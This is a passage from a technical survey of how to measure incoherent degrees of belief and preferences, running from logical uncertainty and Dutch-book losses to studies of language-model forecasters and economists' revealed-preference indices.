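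Gaifman and Snir knew about the problem and proposed to call a set of probabilities definable if a formula defines the probabilities of simple empirical statements, because these determine the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that these statements contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so the proposal gives up the rich language that Putnam wanted. They get a better result by replacing truth with provability. A formula can define some probabilities that are coherent in this weaker sense, although no program can compute them.

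All of these results depend on the size of the agenda. For any finite list of sentences, a program could store coherent probabilities in a table, though if Goldbach's conjecture is on the list, we may not know which table is right. The results also depend on the agent being certain of the Peano axioms. An agent convinced that 0 is the only number, and that "1" is another name for it, could settle every sentence of arithmetic by a finite check. It would be perfectly coherent but mistaken about arithmetic.

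A program can also approach coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues build on work by Abram Demski, who in 2012 described a program whose estimates for each sentence converge to coherent probabilities as it runs. But convergence alone barely constrains the earlier estimates. A program could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities for a million years, find a proof, and only then switch to 1.

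Garrabrant and colleagues therefore propose an extra condition, inductive coherence. Suppose that a fast program can write out an endless series of triples of sentences, and that the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each triple is true. The agent's estimates at stage n for the nth triple must then sum to a value that approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs lengthen too quickly for the agent to find them in time. Logical induction, a criterion that appeared later in 2016, is stronger, but it still allows incoherence at every finite stage.

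### An agent inside its own world

Even an agent with unlimited computing power, able to settle every question of arithmetic at once, can be unable to reach coherence if it is part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that the usual picture of a rational agent fits one that is larger than its environment. Such an agent can keep an exact model of the environment, or of every way the environment might be, and think through the consequences of every possible action. An embedded agent cannot do this in any straightforward way, because it is part of the environment. A fully detailed model would have to include the agent itself, and that part alone would be as big as the agent.

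A memory of a thousand bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If the world consists of that memory and a light switch, it has twice as many states, so the memory cannot have a different state for each state of the world. This limits how much detail an agent can represent, but it doesn't prevent the agent from knowing its own design. For example, a short program can print its own complete text.

An agent that reasons about itself can face a problem that more memory would not solve. Suppose a machine assigns a probability to the statement that it will press a button, and it is wired to press the button if that probability is below one half and to leave it alone otherwise. Suppose also that the machine is certain how its wiring works and can read its own probabilities exactly. Then no probability it assigns to the statement is coherent with what it knows. If the probability is below one half, the machine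 will press the button, so the probability should be 1. If the probability is one half or more, the machine won't press the button, so the probability should be 0.

The machine could avoid this problem by, for example, being slightly unsure of its own probability or leaving its own actions out of its agenda. It is also unusual, since most agents do not act to defeat their own predictions.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a "grain of truth" problem, in which the real world is not among the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose an agent believes that a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. In fact the coin lands heads seven times in ten. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, conditionalisation gives odds of about 1,260 to 1 that the coin is fair. The agent is now almost certain of something false, and further tosses will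 probably make it more certain.

The agent still obeys the laws of probability, since its probabilities add up to 1 and it updates by the right rule, but it is inaccurate. The missing possibility affects its coherence only when something happens that it had ruled out. If the coin lands on its edge, which has a probability of 0 under both hypotheses, conditionalisation requires the agent to divide zero by zero. The laws of probability then don't determine what it should believe next.

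### Zynda's argument for degrees

Even if nobody can be coherent about everything, Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, regards coherence as an ideal that still has a bearing on how we should think. He grants that it is not an absolute requirement of rationality. He is replying to the charge that appeals to ideal rationality make the probability laws either irrelevant to real people or implausible as a standard for them. The philosophers Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga had raised doubts of this kind.

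Zynda argues that a standard of perfect rationality can matter to people who will never meet it, so long as it comes with a structure that lets us make sense of one imperfect state being closer to the ideal than another. He develops a theory of degrees of belief that includes incoherent ones, and shows how to order them from less to more coherent.

His reply depends on the ordering. Without it, every real person would simply be incoherent, whatever they did, and someone who corrected a 1.1 to a 1 would have no more reason to be pleased than someone who changed it to a 3.

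The impossibility of perfect coherence does not imply that people differ in how close they come to it. No fraction equals pi, but 22/7 is closer to it than 3 is, and 355/113 is closer still. We can compare these fractions because we can subtract each from pi, and we could do so even if some fraction did equal pi. There is also no largest whole number, but a million is no closer to being the largest than ten is, because infinitely many whole numbers are larger than either.

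We also cannot derive the scale from the claim that coherence guides real people. Zynda's condition implies that if an unattainable ideal guides us, it makes sense to speak of being nearer to it. But a critic who thinks such talk is meaningless can accept the condition and conclude that coherence guides nobody. To answer the critic, we need to say which of two incoherent agents is nearer to coherence, and why.

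We can't usefully measure an agent's incoherence by counting the sentences of arithmetic whose probabilities it would have to change to become coherent, with the Peano axioms certain. By the computability result, any agent that a computer can run would have to change infinitely many. If finitely many changes were enough, we could store in a table which of the corrected probabilities were above zero. Using that table and the agent's other probabilities, a computer could go down the list of sentences and build a complete consistent extension of the axioms, which no computer can do.

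By this count, a program that has learned every theorem in the textbooks does no better than one that gives every sentence a probability of 0.3. To tell them apart, we have to restrict the agenda or give some sentences more weight than others. For instance, we could give the first sentence on a list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that infinitely many errors have a finite total. But we would have to choose the order of the list, and a different order could reverse the ranking of two agents.

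## Measuring incoherent beliefs by guaranteed loss and distance

On a finite agenda an agent can make only finitely many errors, so a measure of incoherence no longer has to weigh infinitely many sentences against one another. Two natural measures are how much an opponent could be sure of winning from the agent and how much the agent would have to change her probabilities to make them coherent. With suitable limits on the bets, the two measures are equal.

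### Capping the stakes

An opponent who has a Dutch book can multiply his winnings by raising the stakes, so we have to divide the sure loss by the size of the bets. Schervish and colleagues size a single bet by the most the agent could lose on it, the most the opponent could lose on it, or what the ticket pays if it wins. For a set of bets, they either add up the sizes or take the largest.

The forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain loses ten cents when she buys a dollar ticket on each. She could lose 60 cents on the rain ticket and 50 on the other, while her opponent could lose 40 and 50. The same ten-cent loss gives six different results, depending on how it is scaled by these possible losses.

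| Size of a single bet | Loss divided by the sum of the sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Most the agent could lose | 0.10 / 1.10 = 0.091 | 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.167 |
| Most the opponent could lose | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.200 |
| Payout of the ticket | 0.10 / 2.00 = 0.050 | 0.10 / 1.00 = 0.100 |

In each case the opponent may choose his bets to make the result as large as possible. Here he can't do better than sell equal numbers of the two tickets.

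The measures based on possible losses behave oddly at the extremes. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.01 to an impossible event. She pays a cent for a ticket that would pay a dollar if the event happened, and she loses the whole cent, so her loss divided by the most she could lose is 1. A probability of 0.9 would give the same score, but the score drops to 0 if the probability is 0. Dividing by the most the opponent could lose means dividing by zero, because he runs no risk. Dividing by the payout gives 0.01 and 0.9, which seems more sensible. Schervish and colleagues acknowledge that this way of sizing bets seems to have better mathematical properties, although in 2002 they had found no practical interpretation for it.

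If we size bets by their payouts, dividing the loss by the size of the bets is equivalent to capping their size. A total cap limits the combined payouts of all the tickets to a dollar. A per-bet cap limits the payouts of the tickets on any one event to a dollar, but lets the opponent bet that much on every event. The guaranteed loss is the most the opponent can be sure of winning under the chosen cap.

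The per-bet cap has to allow fractions of a ticket. In *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, De Bona and Finger (2014) examine a version, which they attribute to the philosopher Julia Staffel, in which the opponent can only buy one whole ticket on each event, sell one or do neither. They prove that some incoherent agents then avoid every Dutch book. For example, suppose an observer of a three-person committee gives each member a probability of 0.5 of voting yes, but gives a majority for yes a probability of 0.8. A majority needs at least two yes votes and the expected number is only 1.5, so the probability of a majority can't be more than 0.75. If each ticket pays $1, an opponent can profit by buying one on each member for a total of $1.50 and selling two on the majority for $1.60. If there is a majority, he owes $2 but collects at least $2 from the members' tickets,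 and otherwise he owes nothing, so he always makes at least ten cents. But he needs twice as many majority tickets as tickets on any one member, so no combination of single whole tickets works. If he instead buys half a ticket on each member and sells one on the majority, he stays within the per-bet cap and is sure to make at least five cents.

### Why the loss equals a distance

To find the guaranteed loss, we list every possible case, such as "rain with wind" or "no rain". Let p_i be the agent's probability for event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in case j and 0 if it doesn't. The opponent buys b_i dollar tickets on event i from the agent, where a negative b_i means that he sells them. His problem is to make G as large as possible while meeting two conditions:

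- Σ_i b_i(M_ij − p_i) ≥ G for every case j, so that he wins at least G whatever happens.
- Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1 under the total cap, or |b_i| ≤ 1 for every event under the per-bet cap.

This is a linear program, meaning that we maximise a sum of multiples of the unknowns under constraints on other such sums. We can remove the absolute values by counting tickets bought and tickets sold separately. Every linear program has a dual, a matching minimisation problem with the same best value. The unknowns in this dual are probabilities π_j for the cases, which must be at least 0 and add up to 1. They give each event i a coherent probability q_i = Σ_j M_ij π_j. The dual minimises the largest of the differences |q_i − p_i| under the total cap, and the sum of these differences under the per-bet cap.

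The guaranteed loss is therefore a distance to coherence. If total stakes are capped at 1, the loss is the smallest amount x such that the beliefs can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than x. If each bet is capped at 1 instead, the loss is the smallest sum of changes that makes the beliefs coherent. De Bona and Finger prove both results and published a journal version of the work as *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (2015). Computer scientists had proposed the distances as measures of inconsistency in databases, while philosophers and statisticians had proposed the losses as measures of incoherence in people. De Bona and Finger credit Robert Nau with describing similar results in a 1981 technical report.

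The loss can't exceed the distance because the opponent can't be sure of winning more than his average gain. For any coherent probabilities q, that average would be Σ_i b_i(q_i − p_i) if q were the true chances. This is at most the largest difference between q and p under the total cap, and at most the sum of the differences under the per-bet cap.

To show that the opponent can reach this limit, we can consider a game in which a rival sets the chances of the cases to keep the opponent's average gain low. If the rival moves first, the opponent can compare q with p. Under the total cap he stakes everything on the event where they differ most, and under the per-bet cap he takes a full bet on every event. The rival therefore does best by choosing the q closest to p. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't affect the result of such a game, so the opponent can guarantee the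 same amount by choosing his bets first.

Checking coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every agenda. But according to De Bona and Finger, programs that add cases only as needed can handle thousands of probabilities in practice.

By both measures, the forecaster who repaired one clash and caused another made progress. She began with 0.6 for rain, 0.5 for no rain and 0.55 for rain with wind. Lowering "no rain" by 0.1 would have made her coherent, so her loss under the per-bet cap was 0.10. She could also have spread the correction by moving rain to 0.55 and no rain to 0.45, so her loss under the total cap was 0.05. She instead lowered rain to 0.5, which left rain with wind too high by 0.05. She could fix this by lowering that number by 0.05, or by moving all three by 0.025. Both measures therefore fell by half, although she still had two pairs of opinions that clashed.

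De Bona and Finger give another reason not to rely on counting clashes. Suppose someone gives 0.51 to rain with wind, 0.5 to rain without wind and 0.8 to rain. The only clash that doesn't contain a smaller one is between the first two probabilities, which add up to 1.01. Lowering the 0.51 to 0.5 removes that clash, but the two kinds of rain then add up to 1, so the probability of rain should be 1, and the 0.8 is too low by 0.2. A measure that ignored the 0.8 while the first clash remained would be close to zero just before the 0.51 reached 0.5, then jump when it did. De Bona and Finger prove that no measure can at once ignore opinions outside such clashes, change smoothly with the probabilities, and be zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

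### Two forecasters whose ranking reverses

Which of two forecasters is more incoherent can depend on whether we use the total cap or the per-bet cap. Suppose the agenda is A, not-A, B and not-B, where A and B are unrelated events. Forecaster X gives all four a probability of 0.45. Forecaster Y gives 0.43 each to A and not-A, and 0.50 each to B and not-B.

Under the total cap, the opponent can buy a half-dollar ticket on A and another on not-A. X sells him the pair for 45 cents and Y sells it for 43. One of the tickets pays 50 cents, so X loses 5 cents and Y loses 7. The opponent gains nothing by also betting on B. Against X, he would still win 5 cents if he spread his dollar over all four events, and Y's prices for B and not-B are already coherent.

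Under the per-bet cap, the opponent can buy a full $1 ticket on every event. X sells him all four tickets for $1.80, and two of them pay out, so X loses $0.20. Y sells him the tickets on A and not-A for $0.86 and loses $0.14, while the tickets on B and not-B bring him no profit. X is therefore more incoherent than Y under the per-bet cap, although Y is more incoherent under the total cap.

The distances are the same as the losses. X has to raise four numbers by 0.05 each, for a total of 0.20, and Y has to raise two by 0.07 each, for a total of 0.14. X therefore needs more change in total, although each of Y's changes is larger.

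The measures disagree because the sum of changes adds up across unrelated parts of the agenda, while the largest change depends only on the worst part. An agent with ten equally incoherent, unrelated pairs has ten times the sum of an agent with one such pair, but the same largest change. De Bona and Finger show that, among a standard family of distances that includes both, only the sum adds up this way and only the largest change always stays between 0 and 1. The total cap suits someone who wants to know the worst error in a set of forecasts, while the per-bet cap is better for judging the forecasts as a whole. Neither measure can fall when the agenda grows, so a fair comparison has to test both agents on the same events.

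The distance also doesn't show which coherent probabilities an agent should adopt. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, a response to Staffel's case for reducing incoherence, discusses a man who gives both heads and tails a probability of 0.2 but knows that the coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. He should keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8. His loss under the total cap is 0.30. If he instead raises both numbers to x, the loss falls to (1 − 2x)/2 and reaches zero at x = 0.5. Under the total cap, 0.5 and 0.5 is the only closest coherent pair. Under the per-bet cap, 0.2 and 0.8 is equally close, since both pairs require a total change of 0.6.

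Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using these measures for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. The person in the earlier example gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 0.1 of being a particular remote digit of pi. Only one value is possible, so an opponent who knew it could buy the ticket on that value from her for ten cents and collect a dollar. Her guaranteed loss under the total cap is therefore 0.90. If she ruled out eight of the wrong digits and gave the remaining two 0.5 each, it would be 0.50. This partial progress would lower her measured incoherence, although she would remain incoherent until she knew the digit.

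### Language models as forecasters

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the total cap to compare fifteen language models. They showed each model a stock's returns for the previous sixty trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. These ranges can be combined into fourteen events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "the return is in one of the middle two ranges". They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users. They did this for one hundred combinations of stock and date from the last five months of 2025.

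In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave 0.4000 to the range just below zero, 0.3833 to the range just above it, and 0.8167 to the two together. The first two numbers add up to 0.7833. An opponent could buy a third of a ticket on each separate range, sell a third of a ticket on the combination, and win about 0.011 whatever the return.

The average guaranteed loss ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since the loss is also a distance, making Mistral's fourteen answers coherent would typically require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Rounding to the four decimal places that Andrews and Sarkar asked for could cause a loss of at most 0.00005, so it doesn't explain GPT-OSS-120B's small loss. Random variation doesn't explain it either, because 95% of the model's answers were identical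 in all five runs.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical. Several of the models had training data from after the dates in question, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. This could account for part of the correlation, though the scores make it unlikely that any model had memorized many outcomes.

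This correlation holds across models and doesn't mean we can infer a model's accuracy from its coherence. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example that we can restate in terms of weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster always knows whether it will rain and correctly gives rain a probability of 1 or 0, but always gives "no rain" 0.5. On each question alone, her probabilities match the frequencies. But her two probabilities add up to 1.5 on wet days and 0.5 on dry ones, so she loses 0.25 per unit staked every day. The error in her answers about "no rain" shows up only when we compare them with her answers about rain. Conversely, the dogmatist who is certain of rain is coherent even on dry days, when the forecast is wrong.

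Andrews and Sarkar also used GPT-OSS-120B to test what makes a model less coherent. Questions that linked two stocks or two days raised the guaranteed loss. Adding questions can never lower this loss, so they also compared sets of equal size, with eight questions each. Four questions asked about the ranges for one stock, and the other four asked whether two stocks would both land in particular ranges. In the linked sets, these four joint questions covered every way the first stock could land in one chosen range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the other sets, the joint questions were spread over different ranges. The loss was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and about 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days. These increases are substantial for a model whose usual loss was 0.002. However, the answers to the linked sets had to satisfy one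 more equation, so the higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that the individual answers were worse.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases increasing the loss about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar inserted a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a comment about that morning's coffee or a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent. Some of the largest increases came from notes in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such a note could easily produce incoherence because the model receives it with every question. If the model moves its answers towards 70% for both an event and its negation, the two probabilities will add up to more than 100%.

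Useful information didn't always reduce the loss. A table showing how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced it, but instructions to count those returns and use the proportions as a starting point increased it considerably, as did a news headline about the company. Asking all fourteen questions at once reduced the loss almost to the level of rounding error, which suggests that much of the incoherence arises because the model answers each question without considering the others.

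The method doesn't require waiting for outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could apply it to returns two, five and ten years ahead. They found losses between 0.007 and 0.008. But their study covers only one kind of forecast, and the loss under a total cap depends only on the worst part of each set of answers. As with X and Y, a model with a few badly inconsistent answers can score worse than one with small inconsistencies everywhere. The fifteen models might have ranked differently under a per-bet cap.

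Andrews and Sarkar call *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, the closest earlier work. Paleka and colleagues also used a measure based on betting profits, but checked selected consistency rules instead of everything coherence requires of a set of forecasts. They too found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate. They also showed that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average across the events, whatever the outcome. For example, if our forecaster changes her forecasts from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45, the sum of her squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

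### Present predictions and expected later ones

All these measures apply to probabilities that an agent holds at one time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) instead measures updating coherence, the agreement between an agent's present prediction and the average of the predictions it expects to hold after learning more. To calculate this average, we take the prediction the agent would make after each possible observation and weight it by the agent's own probability for that observation. The agent meets the condition for updating coherence if this average equals its present prediction.

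The forecaster with the barometer broke this condition. She gave rain a probability of 0.6, but her two equally likely later predictions, 0.8 after a low reading and 0.5 after a high one, averaged 0.65.

An agent that always conditionalises meets the condition, but an agent can also meet it by luck. Suppose the forecaster's present opinions imply that she should move to 0.8 after a low reading and 0.4 after a high one. If she mixes up the two predictions, her average later prediction is still 0.6. The condition also covers only one prediction and one planned observation at a time, so an agent can satisfy it for the barometer and violate it for the newspaper.

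Reason and colleagues calculate the largest sure loss that a violation allows. Suppose the forecaster has one dollar and buys a ticket from a bookmaker that pays a dollar if it doesn't rain. She pays 40 cents, her present price. She also sells him a promise to pay him, this evening, whatever she then thinks a no-rain ticket is worth. She expects that to be 20 cents after a low barometer reading and 50 after a high one, so she charges the average, 35 cents, and is now five cents down. In the evening she pays him what she promised, and he uses the money to buy a no-rain ticket from her at her new price. The ticket she has sold cancels the one she holds, so she stays five cents down whatever the barometer shows and whether or not it rains.

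To limit the stakes, Reason and colleagues require the agent to have enough money to cover everything she has sold, not counting any matching tickets she holds. After a full-sized trade the forecaster would have only 95 cents, which can't cover a dollar ticket, so the bookmaker has to reduce the trade to 1/1.05 of a ticket. He then makes about 4.8 cents. In general, he can take a fraction D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, where D is the total variation distance between P and Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outcomes, which for our forecaster is 0.05. Reason and colleagues prove that no other combination of fair trades can guarantee more. When D is 1, its maximum, the agent loses half of her wealth.

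D is hard to estimate for a complicated model, and it doesn't account for how much the model's predictions normally move. Reason and colleagues therefore propose an incoherence ratio, which is the squared distance between P and Q divided by the average squared distance between each later prediction and Q. For the barometer, P and Q differ by 0.05 and each later prediction differs from Q by 0.15, so the ratio is 0.0025/0.0225, or about 0.11. Suppose another forecaster also starts at 0.6 but moves to 0.66 after a low reading and 0.64 after a high one. Her D is the same, but her ratio is 25 because her prediction rises by nearly the same amount whatever the reading, so she could have predicted almost all of the change in advance.

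A researcher can estimate the ratio without real outcomes by generating imaginary observations from the model's own predictions, updating the model on each one and comparing the results. For predictions of continuous quantities, Reason and colleagues use a distance that is easier to estimate than total variation but can miss some differences. The ratio also depends on the task and on the size of the planned update, so they only compare models on the same problem. For the same systematic error, a model whose updates contain more random noise gets a lower ratio, so a low ratio does not always mean that a model is more coherent.

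On eight datasets, models that update by exact conditionalisation had ratios indistinguishable from zero. A simple form of logistic regression had a typical ratio below 0.01, while CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a typical ratio of about 0.9 on the datasets with numerical targets. The most accurate model was often not the most coherent. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets. But on all five classification datasets, TabPFN's ratio was at least about ten times that of a less accurate rival.

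Reason and colleagues then examined whether updating incoherence leads to worse decisions, using models that choose which data to collect next. A model can score a possible observation by the expected reduction in its uncertainty. One standard formula subtracts the expected remaining uncertainty from the uncertainty in the present prediction P, and another subtracts it from the uncertainty in the average later prediction Q. The two formulas give the same score for a coherent model, because P and Q are the same, but an incoherent model may choose different data depending on which formula is used.

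The choice of formula can matter a great deal. In one experiment, an approximate version of linear regression started with 25 data points and chose 100 more. It ended up with worse data than random choice would have given when it used the formula based on P, but did almost as well as an exact model when it used the formula based on Q.

In a second experiment, with eight approximate models and a thousand simulated problems, the two formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Models with a higher incoherence ratio tended to have more distorted scores (rank correlation 0.73). But the ratio didn't predict the loss from a changed choice, which depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions had been before the update. Two of the models, a neural network trained by a method called Bayes by Backprop and a transformer-based model, were about equally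 incoherent. Yet the formulas led to different choices in 80% of the first model's decisions and 26% of the transformer's, and the loss from each changed choice was more than eight times as large for the first model.

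## Measuring incoherent preferences from choices

We can check a forecaster's stated probabilities directly against the laws of probability, but agents seldom state their utilities, so we usually have to infer them from choices. A single choice shows which option the agent took, but not how strongly it cared. The measures of incoherent preferences differ mainly in how they make up for this missing information.

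### Counting cycles

The simplest data come from an agent that chooses once between each pair of options on a list. If no ranking fits all its choices, at least one set of three options forms a cycle, as when the agent takes a pear over an apple, a plum over a pear, and an apple over a plum. In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting these cyclic triples.

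We don't have to inspect every triple to count the cycles. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others, and in a cycle none does. An option that wins s of its choices beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. With n options there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so the number of cyclic ones is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ_i s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

Suppose the agent also chooses cherries over every other fruit and every other fruit over figs. Cherries win four choices, figs win none, and the apple, pear and plum win two each. Of the ten triples, 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 have no cycle, so the only cycle is the one among the apple, pear and plum.

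Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max, the largest possible number of cycles, is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For five fruits, T_max is 5, so our agent scores 0.8. The coefficient can be computed without a set of right answers, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recommends it as a check on rankings compiled from pairwise comparisons.

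An agent that flips a coin for every choice will make a quarter of its triples cyclic on average, because the three choices in a triple can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely ways, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. This share is the same for a list of any length, but the agent's average coefficient falls as the list gets longer. For odd n, it is 3/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three options, 0.5 for five and 0.14 for twenty-one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance on a list of five, but well above chance on a list of twenty-one. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on maps, used software that reports the number of cycles expected by chance along with the coefficient.

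One slip can also produce several cycles. Suppose an agent ranks five fruits from best to worst and follows the ranking in every choice but one, in which it takes the worst fruit over the best. Each of the three fruits in between forms a cycle with those two, so the coefficient is 0.4, which is below the coin-flipper's average. Yet reversing one choice would make this agent's choices transitive, just as it would for the agent with the apple, pear and plum. The two agents are equally far from coherence if we count the choices that would have to change, but not if we count cycles. Choosing the worst fruit over the best is arguably the more serious mistake, but the same mistake would have produced only one cycle if there had been only one fruit in between.

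Cycles don't always come from carelessness. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), in which participants judged which of two coloured objects looked closer, points out that people can agree closely with one another while each makes cyclic choices. Cycles are also common when the options are hard to tell apart. An agent that is indifferent between all five fruits has perfectly coherent preferences, but if we make it choose, it may choose at random, in which case it will score about 0.5.

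### Utilities behind noisy choices

We can allow for error by repeating each choice many times. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value for the agent, but that the agent perceives this value with a random error that varies between occasions and follows a bell curve. The agent picks whichever option seems better at the time. The closer two options are in value, the more often the error reverses the choice.

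The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952 with a simpler formula. If the options have utilities u(x) and u(y), the agent chooses x over y with probability e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)), so the odds of choosing x depend only on the difference between the utilities. To fit the model, a researcher finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

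Suppose an agent takes a pear over an apple 75% of the time, and an apple over a plum 75% of the time. In each case the odds are 3 to 1, which means a utility difference of about 1.1. The model predicts odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 for a pear over a plum, or 90%, which we can compare with what the agent does. More options give more such predictions, because n options have only n − 1 independent differences in utility but n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

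If the predictions hold, a single set of utilities summarises the agent's choices, and the agent reverses its choices no more often than we would expect from random error. But an agent that chooses by flipping a coin also fits the model perfectly, with equal utilities for everything. The model can't distinguish how much an agent cares from how well it judges, because only the ratio of the utility difference to the error affects the choices. An agent that cares a lot about fruit but sees it badly can make exactly the same choices as one that sees it well but hardly cares. A good fit also doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility, because if some of the options are gambles, the model gives each gamble a utility of its own. To test expected utility, the researcher has to require that each gamble's utility equal the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and see how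 much worse the fit becomes.

The model can fit badly even when the agent's preferences aren't cyclic. If our agent took the pear over the plum only 60% of the time, the model would fit badly. But the agent would still favour the pear over the apple, the apple over the plum, and the pear over the plum. Its choices would break only the model's rule for combining odds, perhaps because pears and plums are harder to compare.

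Weak cycles are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences among pear, apple and plum, but chooses its favourite in each pair only 55% of the time. By symmetry, the best-fitting utilities are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. With a hundred choices per pair, chance alone would produce a discrepancy this large on the standard test of fit about 8% of the time, so most researchers would not reject the model. Counting cyclic triples is a poor way to find such problems. In the simulations in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), a test based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count had limited power to detect a bad fit. A test that pooled information from all the comparisons did substantially better, because each triple provides little information on its own.

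### Purchases under a budget

We learn more from a purchase than from a choice between two fruits, because the shopper has passed over every other bundle of goods she could have afforded. If another bundle would have cost no more than the one she bought, economists say she has revealed that the one she bought is at least as good to her. If the other bundle would have cost less, she has revealed a strict preference for the one she bought, assuming she could have spent the money saved on something she wanted.

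The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles in these revealed preferences. If purchases reveal that bundle A is at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and so on down to Z, then no purchase may reveal a strict preference for Z over A. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when a single utility function, one that always favours having more, can explain them all.

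Suppose an agent buys four pears and one plum when pears cost $2 and plums cost $1, but buys one pear and four plums when pears cost $1 and plums cost $2.

| Prices | Four pears and a plum | A pear and four plums |
|---|---|---|
| Pears $2, plums $1 | $9 (bought) | $6 |
| Pears $1, plums $2 | $6 (bought the other bundle) | $9 (bought) |

Each time, the agent spends $9 when it could have bought the other bundle for $6. It therefore reveals a strict preference for each bundle over the other, so no utility function fits its choices. Economists have several ways to measure how severe this inconsistency is.

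Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, is arguably the most common measure, according to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). For a given fraction e, we count a bundle as passed over only if it would have cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The index is the highest e (strictly, the upper limit of the values of e) at which the choices no longer violate GARP. Here it is 2/3, because two thirds of $9 is $6, and neither bundle would have cost less than $6 when the agent chose the other. We can regard the agent as maximising a utility function if we let it waste a third of its money.

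Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead ask how much a trader could take from the agent. The trader buys four pears and a plum for $6 when pears are cheap and sells them to the agent for $9 when pears are dear. He does the same with the other bundle when plums are cheap and dear. He makes $3 on each, or $6 in total, and the agent has spent $18, so the money pump index is 1/3. In general, if a cycle consists of bundles x₁ to x_n bought at prices p₁ to p_n, the index is

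Σ_k p_k · (x_k − x_{k+1}) / Σ_k p_k · x_k,

where p · x is the cost of bundle x at prices p, and the bundle after the last is the first. Echenique, Lee and Shum treat the trader as fictional and take no position on whether such traders drive incoherent consumers out of real markets.

The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number, or share, of purchases that a single utility function can explain. In our example we have to drop one of the two purchases, so the index is 1/2. The index doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. If the two prices were $1.01 and $1 instead of $2 and $1, the agent would spend $5.04 each time when the other bundle cost $5.01. Afriat's index would rise to 0.994 and the money pump index would fall to 0.006, but the Houtman–Maks index would still be 1/2. However, we can calculate it without shrinking any budgets, so it also suits choices for which shrinking a budget makes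 no sense. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for this reason.

Afriat's index and the money pump index agree in our example because both purchases are equally wasteful. In other cases they can be nearly opposite, because Afriat's index depends on the least wasteful purchase in a cycle, while the money pump index depends on all of them. In an example adapted from Echenique, Lee and Shum, an agent buys one pear and one plum for $10.10 when pears cost 10 cents and plums $10. The same money would have bought exactly 101 pears. When both fruits cost $1, the agent buys 101 pears for $101, although a pear and a plum would have cost $2. The second purchase wastes $99 of the $111.10 spent in total, so the money pump index is about 0.89. But Afriat's index is 1, the score of a perfectly coherent agent, because the agent could only just have afforded the 101 pears the first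 time, and the slightest reduction in that budget breaks the cycle.

Dean and Martin's minimum cost index is the smallest share of total spending we have to disregard to break every cycle. Here it is 3/18, or 1/6, since ignoring one of the two $3 comparisons is enough. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), which compares these indices, notes that the minimum cost index responds to both the number of violations and their severity.

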